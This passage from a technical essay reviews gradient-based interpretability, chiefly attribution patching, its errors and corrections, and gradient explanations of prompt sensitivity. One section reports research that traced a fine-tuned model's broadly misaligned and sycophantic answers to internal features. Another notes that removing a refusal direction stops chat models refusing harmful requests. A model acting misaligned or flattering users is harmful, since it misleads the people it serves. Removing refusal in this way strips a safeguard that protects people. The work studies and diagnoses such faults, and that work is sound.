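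The predicted order of the components was more accurate than the predicted sizes of their effects. Zhang and Wang measured agreement in order with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia 410M to 0.72 for Gemma 2 2B on factual recall, where the size error was over 50%. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the top 20 predictions from attribution patching included 95% of the 20 most important heads. They missed a head in the fifth layer that ranked 7th by actual effect but 27th by predicted effect, because the prediction was 4.4 times too small.

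Accuracy can also differ sharply between two models with the same purpose. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions* (2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accurate predictions on one model are weak evidence that the method will work on another.

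### Correcting the predictions

The largest part of the error usually comes from curvature. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the activation, a better prediction is

g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ.

When all of h is replaced in the toy network, the second term is −0.392, which changes the prediction from −0.540 to −0.932. The actual effect is −1. Splitting the replacement into two equal steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature halfway gives a prediction of −0.992.

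Zhang and Wang traced the curvature to the layers after the patched component. Some earlier corrections use the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, but the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on the neuron's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, which is worse than making no correction.

Correcting for the network's curvature reduced the error for Llama 3.1 8B on indirect object identification from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% with five steps. On factual recall, five steps reduced the same model's error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Enough small steps would in principle reproduce the actual effect of a smooth change, so the large remaining error suggests that the curvature varies sharply between the two activations. A single correction can also overshoot. For Pythia 410M on indirect object identification,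 it raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, although five steps reduced it to 18.0%.

The correction needs extra backward passes for each component, which loses much of attribution patching's speed. Zhang and Wang therefore use the ratio of the second term to the first as a warning sign. In the toy network, this ratio is 0.04 for head 1 and 0.73 for the replacement of all of h. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the ratio is more useful for choosing which components to check than for concluding that an estimate is wrong.

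Another approach is to measure some effects exactly and learn from the errors in the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. On a single prompt, many of the errors had the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur on other prompts for the same task. The shared sign cannot come from the softmax, the only source of error in the toy example, because their output score was the logit difference, which is linear in the last hidden state.

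One method uses activation patching to measure the effects of 256 neurons in a layer. Some of these neurons form a representative sample, and the others are the neurons with the largest predicted effects. The method then adds the sample's median error to the prediction for every neuron it didn't measure. Compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest predictions, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on Gemma 2 9B and by 14% to 18% on Qwen3 32B.

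The number of exact measurements needed without such a correction depends heavily on the task. In Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues measured neurons' exact effects in order of predicted effect until the total error in a layer fell to 1% of the total effect. This took 32 measurements for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect object identification and 5,664 for factual recall, out of 14,336 neurons. Factual recall was also the hardest case in the tests by Zhang and Wang.

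Errors measured on earlier prompts can also be used to correct the predicted average effects of attention heads on new prompts. This correction removed 75% to 79% of the error on factual recall in two models, but it increased the error on indirect object identification in Qwen2.5 7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to selection bias, because they had measured mostly the heads with large predicted effects, which do not represent a head's typical behaviour.

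### The length of a change is a poor guide to its effect

Patches test the gradient on changes that another prompt produces. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) instead added random vectors of various lengths to the activations of GPT-2. They recorded the change in the model's loss, the negative log-probability of the actual next token. The gradient of this loss is −g, so the first-order prediction keeps its size but changes sign.

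The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss. A perturbation's effect could vary by a factor of up to about 1,000 depending on its direction. The first-order prediction generally correlated more strongly with the actual effect, especially in later layers and for smaller perturbations. These are rank correlations, which measure whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so a prediction that was always ten times too small would score just as well.

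The length of a step predicts its effect poorly because the effect also depends on the step's direction and the gradient's length. In the toy network, a step of length 1 directly against the gradient lowers log p(A) by 0.609, about 100 times as much as a perpendicular step of the same length.

Olmo and colleagues also compared random directions with the differences between pairs of real activations. From layer 3 onwards, the loss had a larger slope along the real differences, even when the random vectors had the same covariance as the model's activations. Tests with purely random vectors may therefore overstate a network's robustness to activation changes that other texts could cause.

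Olmo and colleagues applied this result to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. Ordinary training minimises the size of the reconstruction error, although a small error in a sensitive direction can damage the model's output more than a large error in another direction. Olmo and colleagues changed the rule for choosing latents so that it ranks each one by its activation plus a multiple of the product of its activation and the size of the loss gradient in its direction.

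When Olmo and colleagues added the direction of one of the resulting latents to GPT-2's activations, the probability of the tokens associated with it rose on average more than five times as much as it did with latents from an ordinary autoencoder of the same type. Human raters found the two sets about equally interpretable. So although the gradient strictly describes only very small changes, it helped to find directions that mattered under much larger ones.

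Later work supports the view that direction matters. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that rotating one part of the residual stream disrupted a model's predictions far more than shrinking it did. Normalisation makes this result likely because it removes most differences in overall length.

Other experiments show why the prediction may fail even for fairly small changes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream at an early layer of six language models, keeping its length constant, and measured how far this moved the stream near the end of the network. Small rotations had little effect there, and the effect became large only beyond a certain angle. Researchers call the flat region an activation plateau. A gradient computed on the plateau measures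 the slope there, so it may poorly predict the response beyond the plateau's edge.

The edge of the plateau also depended on direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built directions from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as gender or wealth. The models responded to smaller rotations towards one of these directions than towards a mixture of two. Random directions showed no such difference. The main experiments measured movement in a later layer, so they did not measure the error of a first-order prediction of log-probability. Olmo and colleagues had already named plateaus as a possible limitation of their method.

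### What could change the output and what did

The gradient measures how much the log-probability would change if an activation moved in a given direction. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the activation and a baseline estimates how much that difference contributed to the log-probability in a given run. The baseline may be zero, an average over many texts, or the activation's value on another prompt.

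Suppose the toy network's average h over many texts is (0, 1), and the current h is (2, 1). The second entry has a gradient of −0.263, so changing it would affect log p(A), but its estimated contribution is zero because it is already at its average. The first entry has a gradient of 0.277 and is 2 above its average, so its estimated contribution is 0.555. Resetting the first entry to zero actually lowers log p(A) by 1.089, so the estimate is largest for the right entry but is only about half the true effect.

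Researchers at OpenAI used actual influence to find the causes of unwanted answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied two models, one of which had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more broadly. For a latent with direction d (of length 1), an activation a at a prompt token, and an average activation ā, they estimated the latent's contribution to the log-probability of a completion as

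(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d).

The first factor is the direction's potential influence, and the second is how far the activation is from its average along that direction. A latent scores highly only if both factors are large and have the same sign. The original formula has a minus sign because it uses the gradient of the loss rather than of the log-probability.

They then compared two completions of the same prompt, one misaligned and one acceptable, by subtracting the acceptable completion's score from the misaligned one's. The causal mask makes the prompt's activations identical for both, so only the gradients differ. The difference in scores estimates how much each latent raised the probability of the misaligned completion relative to the acceptable one. Subtracting also removes much of what the two completions have in common. For the first model, they averaged the scores over prompt tokens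 and over 35 pairs of completions. For the second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, they used 148 pairs.

Both studies tested the 100 latents with the highest attribution scores by steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They checked whether suppressing a latent made the misaligned model behave better and whether adding it made a separate, aligned model behave worse. For comparison, they also tested the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models. In both studies, the attribution set contained more latents that changed behaviour, and the average change was larger. The same latent ranked first in both, and steering with it produced provocative and extreme language. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than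 any other latent in either set.

This is good evidence that the method finds useful latents, but steering a different model with a latent mainly shows what the latent can cause, not necessarily what caused the original answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend the gradient alone for finding directions to steer with, and attribution for explaining a completion the model produced. The closest test of their formula would be to repeat the original run with each latent reset to its average, and compare the change in log-probability with the estimate.

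Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to this in *Beyond Input Activations*, with zero as the baseline. Their method, GradSAE, multiplies each latent's activation by the gradient of the answer's logits with respect to that activation, and averages the product over the input tokens. They used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, set the highest-scoring latents to zero, and counted how many answers still matched exactly. They repeated the test with latents chosen by average activation alone.

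| Latents set to zero | Still correct, chosen by GradSAE | Still correct, chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 91.8% |
| 20 | 39.5% | 85.5% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 75.4% |

Removing ten latents chosen by GradSAE harmed the model's answers more than removing thirty chosen by activation. Removing the ten with the lowest positive scores left 98% of the answers correct. So a strongly active latent can matter little to the answer, and the gradient helps identify the ones that matter. The experiment tests only the ranking, because it does not compare the predicted size of each effect with the measured size.

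The same latents were much less effective for steering. Shu and colleagues removed the top ten latents for one question and inserted the top ten from another question about the same passage. The model then gave the other question's answer 8.0% of the time, compared with 4.6% when the latents were chosen by activation. Latents that are necessary for an answer are evidently not enough to produce it in another context.

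### Gradients of an internal direction

The gradient can also be taken of the amount of some direction u in a later activation h, instead of a log-probability. This amount is the dot product u · h, and its gradient with respect to an earlier activation k is the transpose of the Jacobian of h with respect to k, times u. In the one-token toy network, where the earlier layer adds half of the first entry of k to the second, the gradient of the second entry of h with respect to k is (0.5, 1). This gradient does not depend on the choice of a target token because its calculation uses no token probabilities.

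Gradients can also be used to study refusal in chat models. Adding a single direction to a chat model's residual stream can make it refuse a harmless request, and removing that direction can stop it refusing harmful ones. Because refusals can start with different words, it is convenient to measure the activation's component along this direction at the end of the prompt instead of the log-probability of any one opening word. The gradient of that component with respect to an earlier layer's activations points towards features that would make the model more likely to refuse.

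In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the features this gradient identified at layer 5 varied by request. They included sexual content and domination for a request about hugging someone, and infectious disease for one about growing bacteria. Adding one of these features to the activations made the model refuse and give a reason that matched the feature. The model had complied with the original requests, so the gradient measured the features' potential influence. The requests were also close to the border between compliance and refusal, where a small change to the activations is most likely to change the outcome.

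## Can it explain why a reworded prompt changes the answer?

Language models can answer the same question differently when its wording changes. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) includes an example in which Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens. The right answer was 10. Of five wordings of the instruction, two produced 10, two produced 8 and one produced 14.

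Liu and Chu have tried to use the activation gradient to explain this dependence on wording, which is called prompt sensitivity. Their experiments give good evidence that differences between hidden states carry part of the effect of a rewording, but much weaker evidence that the size of the gradient explains that effect.

### The argument

Liu and Chu define prompt sensitivity as the difference in one next token's log-probability between two prompts with the same meaning. Their argument has four steps:

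1. Choose a layer and treat the network above it as a function that turns a hidden activation h into the target token's log-probability. The two prompts give two activations, h₀ and h₁.
2. Expand this function to first order around h₀. The predicted change is g · (h₁ − h₀), where g is the gradient at h₀.
3. Drop the remainder, on the grounds that prompts with the same meaning lie close together.
4. Apply the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which states that a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths.

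The result is

|change in log p(y)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

If the right-hand side were close to zero, rewording the prompt could hardly change the log-probability. Liu and Chu argue that it is not small in language models, because the models move apart prompts that have the same meaning.

They contrast this with image classification. They trained ResNet-101 to sort small pictures into ten classes and measured the average distance between pictures of the same class after each block. The distance shrank through the first three of the network's four stages. In the third stage, it was smaller at points in training when the network was more accurate. A continuous function gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a language model that clustered rewordings in this way should give them similar answers.

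### What Liu and Chu found

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with up to four billion parameters, three each from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5 families and two from Llama3.2. They took 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets (ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA) and put them into 12 prompt templates. They also used 500 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of open-ended tasks. The target token was the letter of the correct option or, for Alpaca, the last token of the reference response.

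In Llama3.2-3B on ARC Challenge, the gradient's norm was higher in the early layers than in the later ones, while the distance between the prompts' hidden states rose from near 0 to about 70. The distance grew faster than the gradient shrank, so the bound rose. The bound tended to rise with depth in every model and dataset tested.

They then compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, a measure from *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) based on whether answers are correct. Each question's score is the proportion of template pairs in which one template gives a right answer and the other a wrong one. The final score is the average over all questions. Twelve templates make 66 pairs, so a question with 11 right answers and one wrong answer scores 11/66, or 0.17. The highest possible score is 36/66, or 0.55, when half the answers are right.

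Within each model family, models with a higher average bound across layers also had a higher PromptSensiScore. Liu and Chu call this correlation strong but give no coefficient, and each family has only two or three models.

### A high bound does not mean a large change

The inequality limits only the first-order prediction, so the actual change can be larger. In the earlier example, where (1, 2) replaces h = (2, 1) in the toy network, the bound is 0.382 × 1.414 = 0.540, but log p(A) falls by 1.000, almost twice as much.

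The third step is the weak point because it assumes that the two hidden states are close together, while the main finding is that they move far apart. Whether a distance of 70 is far depends on the length of the residual stream, which Liu and Chu do not report. However, replacing one prompt's residual stream with another's is the kind of change for which Nanda found gradient-based predictions to be poor.

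The bound can also be far too high, because it ignores the angle θ between the gradient and the difference. The first-order prediction is

g · (h₁ − h₀) = ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ.

The toy network's perpendicular step changed log p(A) by only 0.006, but its bound is 0.382. With 3,000 entries in the vector, roughly the width of Llama3.2-3B, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the gradient, which would make the bound about 55 times the first-order prediction. Differences between real prompts are not random, and Olmo and colleagues found that the loss has a larger slope along them, so the usual gap is probably smaller.

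A high upper bound therefore cannot show that a large change occurs. In Liu and Chu's comparison of target tokens, the tokens with the highest bound had the smallest actual changes. Liu and Chu already had both vectors, so computing the dot product for each pair of prompts would take almost no extra work. Comparing that product with the actual change would test the explanation much more directly.

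### Why the bound rises with depth

For a given pair of prompts, the actual change in log-probability is the same whichever layer we choose. A bound that rises with depth therefore doesn't mean that the effect of rewording the prompt grows from layer to layer. If the bound were valid at every layer, the lowest value would be the tightest limit on the change.

It can rise simply because information takes several layers to reach the last position. Liu and Chu use one vector per prompt, apparently the hidden state at the last position, but much of the difference between two prompts starts at other positions. The two-token toy network with quarter copying shows the effect. If we again change the first token's embedding from (0, 2) to (2, 0), we get these values at the second position:

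| Point in the network | Distance | Bound | Actual change in log p(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0 | 0 | 0.267 |
| After layer 1 | 0.707 | 0.270 | 0.267 |
| After layer 2 | 1.414 | 0.540 | 0.267 |

The gradient's norm is 0.382 at all three points. At the embeddings, the bound is zero even though the output changes, because the whole difference is still at the other position.

Distances can also grow because the vectors get longer. If two vectors both become four times longer and the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them also quadruples. Liu and Chu scaled every ResNet vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2, but the distance of 70 in Llama3.2-3B is unscaled. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the residual stream vector lengthens rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. According to *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), its length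 grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 Small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B.

Gradients tend to be smaller when the residual stream has a larger norm, so this growth could also explain why the distance and the gradient move in opposite directions. In some Pythia and GPT-2 models, the distance dropped abruptly at certain layers just as the gradient jumped. The bound multiplies the two, which largely cancels the effect of scale, so its rise is better evidence of divergence than the rise in distance.

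Other evidence suggests that language models do place sentences with the same meaning close together. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied about 2,000 English sentences and their paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They checked whether sentences that were nearest neighbours among the originals were also neighbours among the paraphrases. Their measure uses only the order of distances, so longer vectors do not affect it. Similarity was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. Two smaller models gave similar results. The study used ordinary sentences rather than prompt templates, but its results show that raw distances are a poor test of clustering.

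Even scaled distances can be misleading. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the hidden states of words such as "bank" in contexts that gave them different meanings, using three models, including Llama-3.2-3B. The angle between the two states was largest in the middle layers and then partly shrank, but the KL divergence between the predictions (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) peaked in the final layers. Swapping late-layer states between contexts changed the output accordingly, so the remaining differences still affected the predictions. This shows that a smaller difference between hidden states can have a larger effect on the output, although the study did not test rewording, since the two contexts differed in meaning.

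### Overwriting one prompt's hidden state

Liu and Chu also replaced one prompt's hidden state at a chosen layer with the other prompt's, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting log-probability with the one the other prompt normally gives. They call this activation steering, but it is a form of activation patching. The table shows the average difference for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge.

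| Where they overwrote the state | Difference remaining (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | – |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 33% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 57% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 71% |

Overwriting reduced the difference in all 11 models and all four multiple-choice datasets, with larger reductions at deeper layers. This is good causal evidence that the overwritten states carry part of the effect of the wording. But if h contained everything the later layers use, setting the distance to zero should have removed the difference completely. The remaining difference of 0.73 to 1.66 nats suggests that later attention layers also used other positions, which the intervention left unchanged.

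The architecture also partly explains the stronger effect at deeper layers. After the last block, only the final position affects the prediction, so overwriting its state there would remove the difference in any transformer. In the two-token network, overwriting the second position's vector at the embeddings leaves a difference of 0.267. Overwriting it after layer 1 leaves 0.080, and overwriting it after layer 2 leaves zero.

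The intervention tests the distance but not the gradient. A sharper test would replace only the part of h₁ − h₀ that lies along the gradient, then repeat the experiment with an equally long part perpendicular to it. If the gradient explains the sensitivity, the first replacement should reduce the difference in output much more than the second.

### Which rewordings move the hidden state furthest?

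Liu and Chu also compared seven kinds of change to a prompt. The starting prompt and its gradient stayed the same, so the bound was higher whenever the hidden state moved further. In most cases, typing errors moved it furthest, followed by formatting errors such as extra spaces, and then synonyms for one to three words. They suggest that typing errors have the largest effect because they change how the model splits words into tokens.

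The position of a replaced word had no consistent effect across models. Replacing a word in the second half of the template moved the state further than replacing one in the first half in the Pythia models, but less far in Qwen1.5-4B.

Liu and Chu also compare "modified" prompts, in which one word was replaced by a synonym, with "misaligned" prompts, in which words were added or moved so that the tokens no longer lined up with the original. They report contradictory results. In the main text, they state that misaligned prompts lie further apart, using Qwen1.5-4B on ARC Challenge as the example. In the appendix, they state that modified prompts lie further apart in every model and dataset, and that this agrees with the main text. The main text is more plausible because some misaligned prompts had a whole instruction moved to the beginning, but neither ranking is reliable until the discrepancy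 is resolved.

All these rankings are of distances between hidden states. They do not show which kind of rewording changes the log-probability most.

### A change in log-probability is not always a change of answer

A model can assign a lower probability to the correct letter and still rank it above the wrong ones. Only four of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token. Others end with the text of the last option or with an instruction. After those, the model may assign more probability to a line break or the start of a sentence, which lowers the log-probabilities of all the option letters together. This may partly explain why Liu and Chu found that, in every model except GPT-2 Small and Medium, the template accounted for more of the variation in logits than the question did.

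*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a similar effect with reworded answer options. Its method scores each option by its most probable wording. For a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy, this raised the average log-likelihood by 1.50 for correct options and 1.79 for wrong ones. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points because the increases largely cancelled out.

Confidence could also explain the correlation between the bound and PromptSensiScore. Zhuo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to wording when more confident in the correct answer. The gradient at the last hidden state shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. High confidence would therefore tend to lower both the bound and PromptSensiScore, even if the distance between hidden states had no effect.

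The results may not apply to newer models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) concluded that modern models are more robust to changes in prompt templates than earlier work suggested, and that much of the reported sensitivity may come from how researchers evaluate answers.

Liu and Chu acknowledge that they examine the log-probability of only one token at a time, and that requiring it to stay constant for every possible token would prevent the distribution from changing at all. A Fisher distance would at least avoid having to choose one token, because it measures a change's effect on all the tokens together. They also accept that a first-order expansion may be inaccurate for such complex functions, and propose adding second-order terms.

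A first-order expansion also misses joint effects that arise above the chosen layer. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, base a rival explanation on such effects between words. For example, "green" and "hand" together can mean a beginner, although neither word does alone. They masked different combinations of words and calculated how much each combination contributed beyond what its parts did. When a small change to the template left the answer the same, 60–80% of the important interactions still changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. So a model's internal processing can change considerably without changing its answer.

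### An earlier study of input gradients

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, used input gradients instead. They kept the template fixed and changed words in the sentence the model had to classify. They measured sensitivity as the proportion of predictions that differed from the most common one. They also took the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to each token's embedding and summed the absolute values of its entries.

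In GPT-JT-6B, the template's tokens had higher average scores than the sentence's tokens, often about three times as high. The larger this gap, the less sensitive the model was to changes in the sentence, with a correlation of −0.76 across five datasets and three prompts. This is consistent with the first-order prediction that changing tokens with small gradients should have little effect. It also fits Liu and Chu's finding that templates influence logits more than questions do.

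However, one of the three prompts stated the answer (for example, "The answer is 0"), so the model could answer without relying much on the sentence. Without that prompt, the correlation weakened to −0.57 (p = 0.083), which is weak evidence of any relationship.

### Measuring the log-probability drop directly

Researchers can measure prompt sensitivity without a gradient by running each version of a prompt and comparing the log-probabilities of the correct answer. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) did this in *Confidence Without Cause* with 155 groups of physics problems. The four versions in each group differed in one detail, and a computer algebra system checked that this detail could not affect the answer.

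In one problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to calculate the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s. The prompt also included the area of the laboratory floor. The model correctly answered 36 joules in all four versions, but changing the floor area from 10 to 80 square metres lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.03 nats, reducing its probability to about 36% of its previous value.

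Mishra and colleagues counted a group as sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 nats between the first version and any other. Of 140 groups, 70 were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only 25 were sensitive for both, so sensitivity depended on the model as well as the problem.

Most of these groups changed an irrelevant number rather than the wording. A few restated a quantity in different units, such as 200 W as 0.2 kW. Qwen was sensitive on all five of these unit-change groups in the main results, with an average drop of 9.0 nats, but five groups are too few to estimate a general rate.

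Large drops in log-probability also need careful interpretation when the answer was already very unlikely. In a problem about torque, the log-probability of the correct answer fell from −45.5 to −55.6 when an irrelevant torque in the problem was close to the correct value. The probability was negligible in both cases, and Qwen answered all four versions of the problem incorrectly.

An experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows why the direction of a change matters, although they did not calculate activation gradients. In 20 sensitive groups, they disabled four attention heads in one layer of Qwen, which removed an average of 97% of the drop, with each group's reduction capped at 100%. Random changes of the same size at the same place removed only 2%. Liu and Chu's bound would be the same for both kinds of change, because it depends on a change's length and not its direction. Mishra and colleagues'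 method had no reliable effect in the other two models they tested.

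## When does a small gradient hide an activation that matters?

An activation that strongly affects a prediction can still have a gradient close to zero. One cause is saturation, where the function from the activation to the output is flat near the current value but steep further away. Another is cancellation, where the activation affects the output along several paths whose slopes have opposite signs. Saturation can occur in the output softmax, in a single attention head or neuron, or over many layers together, and a fix for one of these often doesn't help with the others.

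### The output softmax

The gradient at the last hidden state is w_y minus the average row, and that average includes the target's own row. Separating the target from the other tokens gives

g = (1 − p(y)) × (w_y − m),

where m is the average row of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities after rescaling them to sum to 1. The factor 1 − p(y) approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the target. Gradients at earlier layers shrink with it, because the chain rule computes them from the gradient at the last hidden state.

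Tripling h in the toy network, from (2, 1) to (6, 3), shows the effect:

| | h = (2, 1) | h = (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| p(A) | 0.727 | 0.953 |
| 1 − p(A) | 0.273 | 0.047 |
| Norm of w_A − m | 1.402 | 1.414 |
| Norm of g | 0.382 | 0.067 |

The distance between A's row and the average of its competitors' rows hardly changes, so the fall in the gradient comes from the model's greater certainty.

The new gradient is (0.047, −0.047). If we set the first entry of h to zero, the first-order prediction for the change in log p(A) is −0.28. The actual change is −3.00, more than ten times as large, and p(A) falls from 0.953 to 0.047.

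The log-probability is nearly flat when the first entry is 6, but its slope rises from 0.047 to 0.955 as that entry falls to 0. Linear extrapolation from the gradient at (0, 3) therefore gives a gain of 5.73 nats for restoring the first entry to 6, almost twice the real gain.

The factor also distorts averages of gradient-based scores over many texts, because texts where the model assigns the target a low probability dominate. Differentiating a logit difference avoids the factor but does not remove any flatness in earlier layers.

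### A correct answer to a local question

The gradient at (6, 3) still gives an accurate estimate of the effect of a small change. Lowering the first entry by 0.1 changes log p(A) by −0.0050, and the estimate from the gradient is −0.0047. The small gradient is misleading only when a researcher treats it as a measure of importance.

A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in an activation, which is enough for some purposes. For example, its norm is useful for judging whether small rounding errors could change a prediction. But attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of large changes, and accuracy for small changes does not make those estimates reliable.

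An activation's importance also depends on the value that replaces it. Setting the first entry to 5 instead of 0 changes log p(A) by only −0.08.

### Attention weights and neurons

Attention heads also contain a softmax. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The scaled dot product of the query with each key is an attention score, and the softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The weights determine how much information the head copies from each position. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score rises, and the curve flattens at both ends.

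Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.993, and replacing its key with the one from another prompt would lower its attention score by 10. The weight would fall to 0.007, a change of about −0.99. But the slope of the weight with respect to the score is initially only 0.0066, so the gradient predicts a change of about −0.07. The slope is just as small when the weight is near zero, so the gradient can also understate the effect of a change that would give a token with almost no weight a large one.

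Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified this as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their improved method, AtP*, includes a remedy called the QK fix, after the initials of query and key. It calculates the attention softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store the queries and keys.
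2. Put a query or key from the corrupted prompt into the clean run and recompute the attention weights.
3. Multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

In the example above, this gives the correct change in the attention weight, so any remaining error comes from later layers. Applying this correction to all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. A test on Pythia-12B supports the diagnosis. When the model had to name a city's country, many of the components that ordinary attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed the attention weights.

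Neurons in feedforward layers can saturate too. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so the gradient with respect to that input is zero even if another prompt would switch the neuron on. Kramár and colleagues avoid part of this problem by patching the neuron's output instead of its input, which leaves one fewer nonlinear step before the final score. To estimate how an earlier component affects a neuron, they suggest estimating the neuron's input linearly and then calculating its output exactly from that estimate.

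### Plateaus around real activations

Saturation can also build up over many layers. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) predicted that small changes to real activations should have little effect on the output. The prediction was based on the theory that networks represent and process more concepts than they have dimensions. Under this theory, the concepts' directions overlap slightly, and the network has to suppress the resulting noise.

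Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such regions in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the residual stream at the last position, after the first layer, with a mixture of two prompts' activations. They then shifted the mixture from one prompt's activations to the other's and measured how far the final residual stream moved from its original value.

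One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then levelled off again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models had almost no plateaus, so networks learn this flatness during training.

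Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B, although they rotated the activations instead of mixing them. They also used an exponent to summarise how the plateau's edge depends on direction. The exponent is 2 if the network treats a mixture of two directions no differently from a single one, and it was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive directions, 2.3 means that an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than either direction alone to leave the plateau, so the plateau is still present along concept directions.

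In *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced plateaus to particular layers in GPT-2 Large. Plateaus became flatter as more layers separated the change from the measurement. Holding the attention outputs constant had little effect, but holding the feedforward outputs constant eliminated the plateaus. The norms of the feedforward layers' Jacobians were small on the plateaus and peaked sharply at the boundary between them. This connects plateaus to activation gradients, because the backward pass multiplies by these Jacobians.

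Activation patching often moves an activation from one prompt's plateau to another's, so a gradient measured on the first plateau may not reflect the jump between them. The near-linear curves for similar prompts suggest that first-order predictions should work better when two prompts are close in meaning, but this advantage may be smaller in larger models, because the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. These experiments mostly measured distances rather than errors in predicted log-probabilities.

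Artificial activations behave differently from real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no plateaus around activations built from sparse autoencoder latents. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that a model's layers pull real activations into distinct regions, and that this separates them from artificial activations with similar statistics. Steering a model towards another language worked better when the researchers adjusted the strength to move the activation into a new region than when they kept it fixed. Gradients at an artificial activation, such as an average or a mixture, may therefore be a poor guide to gradients at a real one.

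### Paths that cancel

The other failure that Kramár and colleagues describe is cancellation. An activation can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.80, for a total of 0.20. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by only 25%, the predicted total is zero.

The toy network with an earlier layer can produce an extreme case. Suppose the layer adds 1.056 times the first entry of k to the second, and k = (2, −1.112), so that h is still (2, 1). If we set the first entry of k to zero, the first-order prediction is −0.555 for the direct effect and +0.555 for the effect through the layer, so the predicted total is zero. But log p(A) actually changes by −1.156. The changes to the two entries of h together make C the most likely token, although C had almost no influence on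 the original gradient.

Kramár and colleagues address cancellation with a method they call GradDrop:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient that passes back through its contribution to zero.
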